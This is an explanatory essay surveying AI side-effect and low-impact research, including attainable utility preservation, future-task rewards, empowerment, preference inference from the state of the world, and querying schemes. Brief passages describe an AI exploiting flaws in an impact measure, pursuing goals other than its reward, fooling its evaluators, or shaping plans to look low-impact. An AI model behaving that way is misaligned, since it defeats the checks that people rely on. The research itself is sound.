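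Turner also considered using only one extra goal, which scores 1 as long as the agent stays switched on. Nobody would then have to choose among goals. But a robot that breaks the piano stays switched on, so its penalty would be close to zero unless its owners were likely to switch it off in response.

The designers would still have to set the size of the penalty. Turner's 2018 version scales it by the effect of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and the designers then gradually raise the permitted impact. He wrote that he saw no value-free way to automatically find the lowest level of impact at which an agent is useful and still safe.

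### What AUP does with the bucket

When Armstrong published his bucket example, he asked which goals the designers would select. A random selection might or might not include goals that depend on the salt or the exact molecules. If it includes them, the robot may protect a bucket that nobody wants, but if it leaves them out, the robot may kick one that it ought to protect.

Turner replied that this was the wrong way to think about impact. In realistic settings, AUP defines its goals in terms of what the robot observes, so he saw no need to consider molecules or what kinds of things the world contains. Kicking the bucket into the pool would change how well the robot could achieve most goals, and a reasonably far-sighted robot would walk around it. He added that AUP has little to do with literal reversibility. Its purpose is to stop an agent from taking people's power away, so that they can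 still get the agent to do what they want.

Krakovna answered that if the designers use information about human preferences to choose the extra goals, AUP is no longer value-agnostic, and Turner and Armstrong agree. If they don't use it, Krakovna argued, AUP may treat a precious bucket and a worthless one alike. Turner had argued that how the designers represent the world makes no difference. Krakovna replied that this holds only among representations that can express what people really want, and that the designers can't be sure they have one of those without information about preferences.

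Her point also applies to goals defined over observations, because a robot's sensors are a level of description. A robot without a salt sensor can't have an extra goal that depends directly on the salt.

Another reader defended AUP on different grounds, arguing that for most goals it does not matter which atoms are in the bucket. A robot that kicks it over and then refills it with water of the same composition can pursue those goals about as well as before, so the loss is roughly the effort of refilling. A carefully balanced mixture takes more effort to replace than plain water, so AUP would give the factory's bucket more protection without being told anything about human preferences. The reader was very unsure whether AUP works in this intuitive way.

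An example with invented figures shows how far the defence goes. There are 100 equally weighted extra goals, 20 of which depend on what is in the bucket, and losses are in minutes.

- **Plain water:** refilling takes 1 minute, so the average loss is 20 × 1 ÷ 100 = 0.2 minutes.
- **The factory's water:** matching the salts takes an hour, so the average loss is 20 × 60 ÷ 100 = 12 minutes.
- **The widow's bath water:** for these 20 goals, any water will do, so the average loss is 0.2 minutes again.

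AUP distinguishes the factory's bucket from plain water, which answers part of Armstrong's argument. But it treats the widow's bucket as plain water unless one of the goals concerns that particular water.

The widow's attachment could still affect the penalty indirectly. If she would pay £500 to get the water back, a robot that has lost the water can no longer earn that £500, and money is useful for many goals. The formula doesn't mention her, but the robot would have to know how much she wants the water to predict the payment. The protection would also be weaker if she had less money, since she could offer less for the same loss.

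### Who picks the future tasks?

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gave a more practical reason for keeping options open: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The paper added a reward for remaining able to complete an unknown future task. For example, if the agent breaks a vase, it can't later put flowers in it.

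Each possible task is to reach a particular goal state. If reaching it takes N steps, success is worth γᴺ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.90, and a goal the agent can no longer reach is worth 0. The extra reward is the average of these values over all possible tasks, multiplied by a weight.

A plain reward for reversibility is the special case with only one future task, returning to the starting state. That reward fails as soon as the agent has to do anything irreversible. Once the agent has broken an egg for an omelette, it has lost the whole reward and has no reason not to set the kitchen on fire. With many future tasks, setting the fire loses the agent much more reward than breaking the egg.

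The sushi problem returns with future tasks, since no later task can use a dish that the customer has eaten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an inaction baseline, an imaginary agent that stays idle. If the agent could reach a goal in n steps and the idle one in n′ steps, the agent's credit was based on the larger number. The agent therefore neither gained nor lost anything by being better placed than the idle one, whereas AUP would have penalized it.

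They tested the idea in five grid worlds. One had the sushi belt, and another had a vase on the shortest path. In a third, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner or to a place where it could still move the box. In the last two, it collected coins among two or three boxes. The coins vanished when the agent took them, so the task itself was irreversible. The table gives the average number of times per run that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

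| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward helped only with the vase, where the agent could finish without doing anything irreversible. With future tasks and a baseline, the agent avoided every side effect in the worlds where the exact method could run. That method ran out of memory with three boxes. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle three boxes, but the agent still trapped about one per run.

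These results show that counting many goals can work better than requiring a return to the old state, but not that it avoids choosing how to describe the states. Krakovna and colleagues gave every state of the grid the same chance of being the next goal, and the programmers had decided what the states were. Under the same rule, if the robot glued the books in the house with the piano, 238 of 240 future tasks would become impossible.

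The designers could give more weight to tasks people are likely to request. If there is a 90% chance that someone will next want music and a 10% chance that someone will want the books reordered, breaking the piano is clearly worse. Krakovna and colleagues describe their method as replacing the hard problem of defining side effects with the simpler one of defining future tasks. That may well be simpler, since a family can more easily say what it does at home than what it would hate to lose. But a forecast of requests is information about what people want. Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of tasks to later work and suggested an agent might learn it from human feedback.

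### Whose options?

Empowerment, an older measure, does not use the list of tasks. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that follows, so it measures how many different states the agent can reliably bring about. If chance plays no part, it equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Breaking the piano then lowers the robot's empowerment by 1 bit under either description. Gluing the books lowers it by about 6.9 bits if the description includes their order, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

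Krakovna and colleagues found a further weakness. Empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach but not on which ones. If an agent destroys a vase but puts another object in its place, it may lose one set of reachable states and gain another of the same size, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero.

All these measures have so far counted the agent's own options. If a robot changes the lock on a family's house and keeps the only key, it can still go in and out but the family can't. Turner acknowledged in 2018 that one might expect the measure to cover what humanity can achieve. He thought this would be complicated, and that using the agent's own abilities as a stand-in produced better behaviour.

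More recent work measures people's power directly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose that AI agents should aim, though not too single-mindedly, to increase people's ability to pursue a wide variety of possible goals. The agent need not know which goals people actually have, but its designers must specify which goals are possible and how to combine different people's power into one number. Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that penalizes inequality.

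*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, shows why the second decision matters. They trained assistants in grid worlds to increase one person's empowerment and found that this could reduce the influence of another person nearby.

Suppose moving some furniture in a shared flat would take one flatmate from 10 options to 16 and the other from 4 to 2. An assistant that maximizes total options would move the furniture, because the total rises from 14 to 18. An assistant that protects whoever has the fewest options would leave it where it is. Even if the two assistants agreed on every state, goal and count, someone would still have to tell them how much one person's loss matters relative to another's gain.

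## Does needing some values make low impact as hard as specifying them all?

If designers have to tell an AI assistant how to weigh one flatmate's loss against another's gain, they might wonder whether to skip the impact measure and instead try to give the assistant a full and correct account of what people want. An assistant with such an account would already avoid harmful side effects, as Naiff and Goel accept.

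This worry mixes up two claims:

- **Some:** a useful impact measure needs some information about what people want.
- **As much:** it needs as much of that information as value specification does.

Low impact can require some information about human values without requiring a full specification of them. A removals firm has to know which boxes are fragile, but not which ones the family loves most or why. In the discussion of the three buckets, Krakovna wrote that impact measures need not be value-agnostic, as long as they require less input about preferences than learning human values in general. Armstrong replied that he and Krakovna fully agreed.

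### Vases and convection currents

Armstrong argued in 2019 that choosing what a low-impact AI should protect is "strictly easier" than writing a utility function that an AI could safely maximize. His evidence was that people disagree enormously about morality but much less about how a low-impact AI should behave. If someone tells the AI to spare the vases in a room and ignore the convection currents, people of almost any political, moral or cultural persuasion will accept the instruction.

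If two people with different values accept the same instruction to have low impact, the instruction can't contain the information that distinguishes their values. Anyone with a full account of either person's values could work out the instruction, but nobody could infer those values from the instruction. Specifying low impact is therefore no harder than specifying values, although this argument doesn't show how much easier it is.

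Naiff and Goel make a similar point about the size of a change. They say that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland is impactful but disagree about whether it is desirable. If one person scores an event at +100 and another at −100, their scores are 200 points apart, but both give the event a size of 100.

### Embryos, sacred sites and wild animals

Agreement is harder to reach when people dispute whether anything important has happened. Suppose a robot in a fertility clinic empties a freezer of surplus embryos. People who believe an embryo has the moral status of a child would see hundreds of deaths, while others would see the disposal of cells nobody planned to use.

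A surveying robot might move some stones on a hilltop and later put them back. A passing walker would say the robot had restored the site, but people who hold the hill sacred might say the robot had desecrated it and that putting the stones back did not undo the desecration.

Another robot might kill the rats on an island to protect nesting seabirds. Someone who cares mainly about species would see this as a modest repair to the island, but someone who cares about each animal would see thousands of deaths.

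Naiff and Goel suggest a conservative rule for such disagreements, under which an act is impactful if it is impactful to any human. If two people assign sizes d_A and d_B to a change, the AI uses the larger. The designers then only have to know that some people think an embryo is a person, without deciding whether those people are right.

The rule works well on the hilltop, where the robot can survey from somewhere else. In the clinic, it overrides patients who want their embryos discarded. On the island, the robot leaves the rats alone and they go on eating chicks. With an inaction baseline, those deaths don't count because they would have happened anyway. The rule therefore favours people who are content with what happens when the robot does nothing.

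Naiff and Goel's rule also gives a lot of power to unusual concerns. They mention that a person who loses a religious faith may stop seeing private blasphemy as a grave matter. Under their rule, one remaining believer would be enough to make it grave for everyone. This is a milder form of Armstrong's problem with protecting every possible utility function, since real people hold far fewer views than anyone could invent. The designers could ignore concerns that fewer than a thousand people share, but then the rule would no longer protect the widow's bucket.

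People who disagree about morality can use the same impact measure for vases and invasions. For embryos, the designers also need a rule about whose concerns count and how much. That rule is a value judgement, though a much smaller one than deciding whether abortion or hunting is moral.

### A rough count in bits

To estimate roughly how much information the designers might save, suppose they have a list of 1,000 features of the world, 20 of which matter to people. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 features from 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 138 bits, or 138 yes-or-no answers.

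Suppose they also want to rank every outcome from best to worst. If each of the 20 features is either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Specifying an arbitrary ranking of them takes log₂((2²⁰)!) bits, or about 19 million.

This comparison overstates the impact measure's advantage, because real values are not arbitrary. People who want their house to stay standing usually want that whatever else happens. A simple model gives each feature a weight and ranks combinations by their total weight. Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* describes such rankings geometrically. Each comparison between two sets of features defines a flat boundary in the space of possible weights, and each region between the boundaries corresponds to one ranking. With 20 features, about 1.7 billion boundaries divide a 20-dimensional space into at most about 2⁵²⁸ regions,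 so specifying such a ranking takes no more than about 530 bits.

Values aren't always additive. In an example from *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018), a shopper wants buns if she can have burgers, but would rather buy nothing than buy buns alone. If the model also includes an adjustment for each of the 190 pairs of features, the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 7,000 bits, still far below 19 million.

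An impact measure may need weights too. With only a list of 20 features, the AI can't determine whether breaking a window is worse than flooding a cellar. To rank changes by total size, the designers have to give each feature a positive weight. Specifying additive values requires the same weights plus one bit per feature, a sign that shows whether the feature's presence is good or bad.

| What the designers specify | Bits needed, at most |
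|---|---|
| Which 20 of the 1,000 features matter | 138 |
| Which 20 matter and how much each one counts | About 650 |
| Which 20 matter, how much each counts, and which direction is better | About 670 |
| Which 20 matter and an arbitrary ranking of all their combinations | About 19 million |

By these illustrative figures, specifying the bare list takes about a fifth of the information needed to specify a set of additive values, while specifying an exactly weighted measure takes about 97% of it. Whether low impact is much easier to specify than values therefore depends on whether the designers can do without exact weights.

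### What the count leaves out

The 138-bit figure assumes that someone has already supplied the 1,000 features. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) attributes negative side effects to designers leaving out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to be important. If the widow's attachment is not among the 1,000, no selection of 20 from them can include it. Picking the 20 directly from a billion candidates would take about 540 bits. Designers who want to specify values in full would need these extra bits too.

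The count also assumes that each feature is either present or absent. If the designers had to choose one of 16 tolerances for each feature, such as how much the salt in a bucket may vary, they would need another 80 bits.

Finally, the 138 bits measure the length of the answer, not how hard it is to find. A safe's six-digit code contains only about 20 bits, but a burglar who doesn't know it may need a million attempts.

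Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, comes closer to measuring that work. He considers people and AI systems that start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, they roughly agree about the expected value of every objective. The number of messages they need is at most of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

Here M is the number of objectives, N the number of participants, D the number of states in the largest task, ε the disagreement they tolerate, and δ the chance of failure they accept. Going from 20 objectives to 1,000 multiplies the first term by 50 and the second by 125,000.

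This is an upper limit, so agreeing on 1,000 objectives might take fewer messages. Nayebi also proved a lower limit, and he concludes from it that nothing can speed up agreement once the number of tasks or participants becomes exponentially large. He takes these results as a reason to aim for a small set of values. But the limit also depends on D, which doubles with each yes-or-no feature in the description, so a measure with few objectives could still require many messages if it covered billions of features.

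### When mistakes are on the safe side

Designers may not need exact weights because some mistakes about impact do little damage. Naiff and Goel point out that the measure mainly has to be accurate for the low-impact actions the AI is supposed to take. It only has to steer the AI away from other actions.

Suppose an AI may take only actions with a measured impact below 10. If the measure scores a disaster with a true impact of 5,000 as 60, the AI still isn't allowed to cause it. If it scores a harmless job with a true impact of 8 as 12, people lose some useful work. The dangerous mistake is to score an action with a true impact of 50 as 8, because the AI may then take it. Designers who are unsure can therefore guess high. They can't err safely in the same way about values, because an AI may pursue an outcome it overrates or destroy one it underrates.

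In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI's motives need not closely resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

However, as Shah warned, a capable AI would search for any flaw in the measure, such as a plan whose impact it underestimates. Suppose the measure wrongly permits one plan in a million, and that plan would be disastrous but earn a very high reward. An AI that picked permitted plans at random would rarely choose it, but an AI that picks the plan with the highest reward may choose it every time. Arbital calls such a plan the "nearest unblocked neighbor" of the one the designers ruled out. Guessing high helps only if the designers guess high about the right plans, including ones they have never thought of.

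### If the measure covers everything, what does it add?

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that an impact penalty can make up for every gap in the reward only if it captures basically everything the designers might care about. He did not see what the penalty would add at that point.

The bit counts give Hubinger some support, because a penalty that needs exact weights contains nearly everything that a set of additive values does. But a penalty can cover everything people care about without specifying who is right when they disagree. For example, it has to include embryos, but not whether discarding them is right. It can also protect things that nobody listed, as in the Moon example. Hubinger's objection is therefore strong against a finely tuned measure but weaker against a broad, rough one.

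Hubinger also described a problem that more information would not solve. Training may produce an AI that pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Adding a penalty to the reward does little to help, because the AI was not pursuing that reward. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) makes the related argument that knowing which motives an AI should have is not the same as knowing how to train them into it. It concludes that most of the work towards low-impact superintelligent AI begins with a better understanding of how AI systems generalize. Designers with a full account of human values would face the same problem, so it doesn't make low impact harder by comparison.

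Hubinger proposed using the mathematics of impact for a different purpose, to check whether a method of pursuing goals serves some goals better than others. If a method improves three goals by 5 points each, the average gain is 5 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0. If it improves one goal by 15 points and the others not at all, the average is still 5 but the standard deviation is about 7. Hubinger's proposal uses this spread, whereas AUP uses the average size of the changes. His formula still needs a set of goals that includes everything people care about, and he listed removing that requirement as future work.

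### A safeguard with the same weakness

Turner wanted to keep impact measures separate from value learning partly because the two might fail together. He also argued that a robust impact measure based on values would already solve the whole alignment problem, since designers could build an AI that maximized the opposite of the measure. But he noted that this argument assumes the measure indicates whether an impact is good or bad. If it indicates only the size of an impact, an AI that maximized its opposite would just change as little as possible.

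His worry about shared failure is harder to answer. Suppose value learning and the impact measure each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, they coincide 1% of the time. If both methods rely on the same faulty information and always fail together, the failures coincide 10% of the time, and the impact measure adds no protection.

How often the reward and the impact penalty fail together depends on the kind of mistake. If the AI has never learned that anyone could treasure bath water, neither its reward nor its penalty will account for the widow's bucket. If it has learned that embryos matter but wrongly concluded that everyone wants them discarded, it will be rewarded for emptying the freezer and still penalised for it. An impact measure that uses the same information as the reward can therefore catch some mistakes about what is good, but not things that both leave out.

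Krakovna told AXRP that research on side effects aims for "minimalistic value alignment", which means capturing a general rule about what people don't want. She was not very certain that this is easier than learning values in general, but she thought a separate low-impact term might make the reward easier to interpret.

For example, suppose a single learned reward gives +3 for emptying the freezer. Its designers can't tell whether the AI has ignored the embryos or has counted them and found a larger benefit. If one term gives +13 for the task and another −10 for impact, they can see that the AI has counted the embryos and how much weight it gave them. They can then find an omission before the AI acts, if somebody thinks to look for it.

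*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds this separation into an AI's goals. Nayebi uses five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The low-impact score is a version of AUP that works with the AI's beliefs about the world. He weights the scores so unequally that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety. If the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.01, the weight on low impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task.

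Nayebi proved that if the AI learns these scores imperfectly, its chance of breaking a safety rule in a one-round game is at most a constant times the total error. The proof holds whichever extra goals the designers choose for the impact score, so it gives some assurance that the AI will respect the score, but none that the score includes the widow's bucket. Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine learning problem of whether the training data cover enough cases and the system generalizes from them.

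### Does a powerful AI need nearly everything?

By 2021 Armstrong had moved closer to the "as much" claim, at least for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He considered a test task from Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate without causing a disaster. If the AI does this with a swarm of tiny robots, it must then decide whether people may use the robots, and which people. Armstrong argued that such an AI trades one impact against another in every decision it makes, and that it needs a good understanding of human values to do this. He thought that even an AI that could safely make a cup of tea would need so much information about preferences that aligning it fully would require little more.

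One reader suggested that an AI might recognize morally neutral effects more easily than improvements. Armstrong replied that neutral acts often involve trade-offs. If a robot moves a bus stop, for example, some passengers walk further and others less. The robot has to compare their gains and losses to judge whether the move is neutral overall.

Shah thought Armstrong had shown only that a safe AI will contain some information about values. He considered this a weak conclusion, because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a lot of it. An AI that faced an unfamiliar choice could explain the options and ask, as a well-motivated personal assistant would.

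Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, distinguished what an AI has to learn from what its designers have to do. He suggested that an AI could learn prevailing norms by watching a lot of YouTube videos. If the norms were more complicated, it would need more videos, but its designers would need no more effort to make it *want* to follow them. He expected that capturing one person's preferences, with their quirks and edge cases, would take the designers much more effort. On this view, the total number of bits in the earlier table matters less than the number people have to supply by hand.

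The same distinction can favour full value specification. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that "what this agent wants" may have a fairly short mathematical definition, whereas the word "undesirable" in "without undesirable side effects" hides a lot of complexity. If so, designers might find it easier to direct an AI towards people's values as a whole than towards low impact. Yudkowsky replied that people have no known utility function. He thought it would be very hard to learn their preferences about unfamiliar outcomes from data on familiar ones, partly because a very intelligent AI could fool the people who judge its work.

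### Big changes and important changes

In the comments on the Arbital entry about low impact, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could learn the values that low impact requires. Yudkowsky had contrasted a general impact measure with trying to teach an AI every bad effect to avoid. Christiano called the second option a "straw alternative". He proposed an AI that avoids changes it predicts a person would call problematic. If the AI predicts badly, it will be unsure about many things, and it can respond by being cautious.

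He then argued that such an AI would do at least as well as one with an impact measure. Suppose it can't learn the complicated idea of an "important change" but can learn the simpler idea of a "big change". If 1% of big changes are important, it can give every big change a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner should predict at least that well, so designers lose nothing by letting it look for a better way to predict which changes are important.

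Suppose there are 1,000 big changes and 10 are important. Of the 1,000, 100 affect people's health, including 9 of the important ones. The learner detects this pattern and gives each of those 100 a 9% chance of being important and each of the other 900 a chance of about 0.1%. People who check the 100 health changes first will find 9 important ones, whereas 100 random checks would find 1 on average.

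The tenth important change is now among the 900 that the learner considers unlikely to matter. A rule against all big changes would have blocked it. The learner can block it too if its designers treat a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as unacceptable, but it will then also block the 990 harmless changes. Christiano's argument therefore holds as long as the learner's probabilities are roughly right. If the learner gives the tenth change a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, even a very cautious threshold may let it through.

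Yudkowsky's main worry was that an AI that learns from labelled examples might acquire a peculiar idea of low impact that fits all of them but fails when the AI gains new options. He compared this to a neural network that misclassifies a carefully chosen pattern of static. If the programmers understood the idea themselves, they would have more reason to expect it to hold in new situations.

He also doubted that people could make up for a poor learner by checking its work. Ten checkers might together manage 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day. If the learner ranks the catastrophic act 1,000th on its list of possible dangers, the act will get through unless the AI is barred from acting at all.

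The team in this example makes 440 checks a day, so it would reach the 1,000th item on the third day, or on the 25th if every item needed a detailed check. A single plan could wait that long, but the checkers would fall further behind each day if an AI produced a new list daily. A general impact measure that lists effects for people to approve has the same problem. Whichever method ranks the dangerous items higher needs fewer checks. Yudkowsky expected any method strict enough to catch disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms.

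Christiano still found learning "much more promising". In his view, machine learning had a better record than working out such concepts by hand, and it fitted existing systems. He also saw little sign that low impact would have a clean theoretical definition. Yudkowsky traced their disagreement to how much programmers need to understand explicitly. He thought nobody could safely build a powerful AI around a safety concept they didn't fully understand.

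Christiano agreed that designers should think about which concept of impact an AI might learn and how it would generalize. He suggested that the two of them might be emphasizing different parts of the same plan. He was most concerned about the change from a weak agent with simple plans to a smarter one that designs its plans partly to look low-impact. Tests on the weak agent would provide few examples of such plans, whether its concept of impact came from a formula or from people's judgements.

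## Where can the information about what matters come from?

An AI that avoids important changes needs information about which changes people consider important. Some of that information is already in the AI's surroundings, because people arrange the places where they live and work to suit themselves. For example, a robot that enters a kitchen with forty unbroken plates could take them as some evidence that people there try not to break plates.

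### What an unbroken vase reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this observation into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. She had been walking about the room before the robot arrived, and the vase is still whole. The program estimates what she wants in four steps:

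1. Assume some reward function for Alice, meaning a set of weights on features such as the number of broken vases.
2. Simulate the ways she might have moved around the room if those were her weights.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as the robot finds it.
4. Adjust the weights to raise that total, and repeat until no adjustment helps.

In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that maximize

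p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, and the sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. In this model, Alice can make mistakes. She nearly always takes an action if it is much better than the alternatives, but chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good.

An unbroken vase is evidence that Alice cares about vases. In an example with invented numbers, she has two equally short routes across the room, one of them straight over the vase. If she doesn't care about vases, she takes that route half the time. If she does, she takes it by mistake 1% of the time. After one trip, an unbroken vase is about twice as likely if she cares (0.99 against 0.5). After ten trips, it is about 900 times as likely. A carpet provides no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she has walked on it.

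The robot then adds Alice's estimated reward to the one in its instructions. Shah and colleagues compared this method with two impact penalties in small grid worlds. One penalized any change in the features the robot started with, and the other penalized the loss of reachable states.

| Test | Penalty on any change | Penalty on lost states | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
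| Toy train moving on a track | Breaks the train | Leaves it running | Leaves it running |
| Apples on trees, some already in a basket | Does nothing | Does not harvest | Harvests apples |
| Train that needs a battery, which the instructions omit | Lets it run down | Lets it run down | Replaces the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

The robot that penalized any change broke the train at once, since a broken train stays in one place. The battery test matters more for impact measures, because using up a battery is irreversible and both penalties therefore discouraged it, even though Alice wanted the train to run. The inference method identified this change as welcome because one of Alice's two batteries was gone and the train was still moving. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since that explanation fitted the scene almost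 as well.

The robot broke the faraway vase because Alice had never had a reason to go near it, so the vase's survival was no evidence of what she wanted. Surprisingly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then treated every square as an equally likely starting point, so some of the simulated histories took her past the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The program also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been there. If the estimate is too short, the program learns little about her. If it is too long, the program becomes more confident about the vase but gives the apples less weight, because somebody who has collected two apples in 100 steps can't want them much.

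Shah and colleagues gave the robot a correct model of how its world works and a hand-written list of features. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021) that without such a model, the robot cannot tell whether people made the world the way it is. Some preferences also leave no trace in the state of the world. People want oxygen in the air, but it is there in spite of what they do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

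The hand-written list brings back the problem of vocabulary, because the program can't learn a weight for a feature that nobody included. Even with the right features, the evidence may be ambiguous. If the widow's bucket has stood by the pool all summer while people swam every day, a robot might infer either that somebody wants it there or that nobody has bothered to move it.

Later work reduced the need for a hand-written list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks to represent the state and infer the actions that probably led to it. In a physics simulator, the program could reproduce a particular skill from a single state of someone performing it. This showed that the approach could work beyond small grids, though copying a skill is different from knowing which side effects to avoid.

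### Features that people steer by

In the discussion of Armstrong's bucket, Krakovna suggested that information from the starting state could provide the weights in an impact measure, without anyone defining their preferences. Michael Cohen proposed using this information to choose the features themselves. He asked whether an AI could look for high-level features such that "existing agents like us seem to optimize simple functions" of them. The AI would then avoid irreversible changes in those features.

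Cohen gave no worked example, but a heated house shows how the idea might work. To predict when the owner will touch the thermostat, an observer who tracks every air molecule would need an enormous description, while one who tracks the temperature needs only the rule that she keeps it near 20 degrees. The list therefore includes temperature but not the paths of the molecules. This method would use evidence about people to choose the level of description, and it would exclude the air currents that make every action irreversible at the finest level.

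If one neighbour keeps switching a street lamp on and another keeps switching it off, the AI can put the lamp on its list without deciding who is right.

The result depends on whose behaviour the AI studies and how much weight it gives to simplicity. If it looks for a short list of features that explains what millions of people do, the list will include temperature and money but probably not the origin of one bucket of water. If it also looks for features that explain what one person does, it may find that the widow never lets anyone empty that bucket, but it would need a long list and would have to watch her closely. Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of what matters to people. People act on habits they would rather not have, and some of them neglect things they would be devastated to lose, such as photographs they haven't backed up.

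### Asking before changing anything

An agent that can't infer whether a change is acceptable can ask a person. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how it might do this with few questions. The agent sorts the features of its world into three groups. It knows that it may change the free features, such as its own position, and that it must not change the locked ones. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the person says otherwise.

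In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Three slower routes go through a closed door, and two of those also require moving a box. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, open the door or move the boxes.

The algorithm first works out the best routes the robot could take under the different possible answers, and asks about a feature only if at least one of those routes would change it. Here that leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes. It drops another door and another box because no answer would lead the robot to touch them. The four remaining features give 16 combinations of locked and unlocked features, and the algorithm had to plan for only 5 of them.

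The robot then chooses a question by considering how much it might regret asking it. Suppose it may ask about only one feature. A route it knows to be safe takes 20 minutes, the carpet route takes 5, and the route through the door alone takes 12.

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. Asking about the door would have saved 8 minutes.
- If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free. Asking about the carpet would have saved 15 minutes.

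It therefore asks about the carpet, which has the smaller worst-case regret. It can calculate this without estimating how likely the owner is to say yes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Before moving, the robot could make one query about a limited number of carpets. The method matched an exhaustive search with less computation. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the query could cover four.

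That robot was assumed to start with at least one safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) removes this assumption. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or shows that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the person.

The order in which the robot asks its questions affects how many it needs. Suppose both possible routes go through the same door, and one also crosses a rug while the other requires moving a box. The door has a 50% chance of being free, and the rug and the box have a 60% chance each. If the robot asks about the door first, half the time the answer is no and it can stop after one question, so it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with whatever is most likely to be free on the most promising route, it needs an average of 2.24.

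The 2018 paper also introduces "revertible" features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end. This applies a reversibility criterion to one feature at a time, and it can reduce the number of questions the robot needs to ask. Closing a door takes the robot only one extra step, so it gains little by asking whether it can leave the door open, and it can ask about the carpet instead.

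All of this relies on a list of features that the robot already has and the person understands. A door is open or closed, so both know what putting it back means. It is less clear what restoring a bucket of water means. If the robot asks the widow whether it may empty the bucket as long as it restores the water level, she might agree because she thinks it will pour the same water back. She would then have permitted the robot to refill the bucket with different water, which she would never have accepted.

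Saisubramanian and colleagues add that people's feedback is expensive to collect and can be biased or late. In 2021 they wrote that finding representations people can understand was largely an open problem. Language models have since made it much easier to phrase a question, but the agent still has to notice that there is something to ask about. An agent that has never considered where water comes from won't ask about it.

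### Five classes of recovery

Owners and software developers can also answer many questions in advance by declaring which actions an agent can undo. Waghmare and Sufi published the five classes mentioned earlier with a suggested policy for each.

| Class | What it covers | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent, within a declared boundary | Act |
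| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or destruction that nobody can repair or compensate for | Never act without explicit permission |

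They used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers. About 62% of the tools are R0, mostly because many only read data, and 21% are R4. A program then looks up the tool's label and checks the details of the request. It assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognize.

The label can depend on a declared recovery contract. For example, a company might declare to the program that an agent may overwrite a certain file because the company saves a copy first. The declaration has to state what the company saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. Without confirmation that the copy exists, the program goes back to the stricter label.

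Sending a public message is R4 even if the agent can delete it later. Deletion returns the channel to its old state, but anyone who read the message still knows what it said. A backup cannot undo that, and under the rules a company cannot lower the label of a disclosure.

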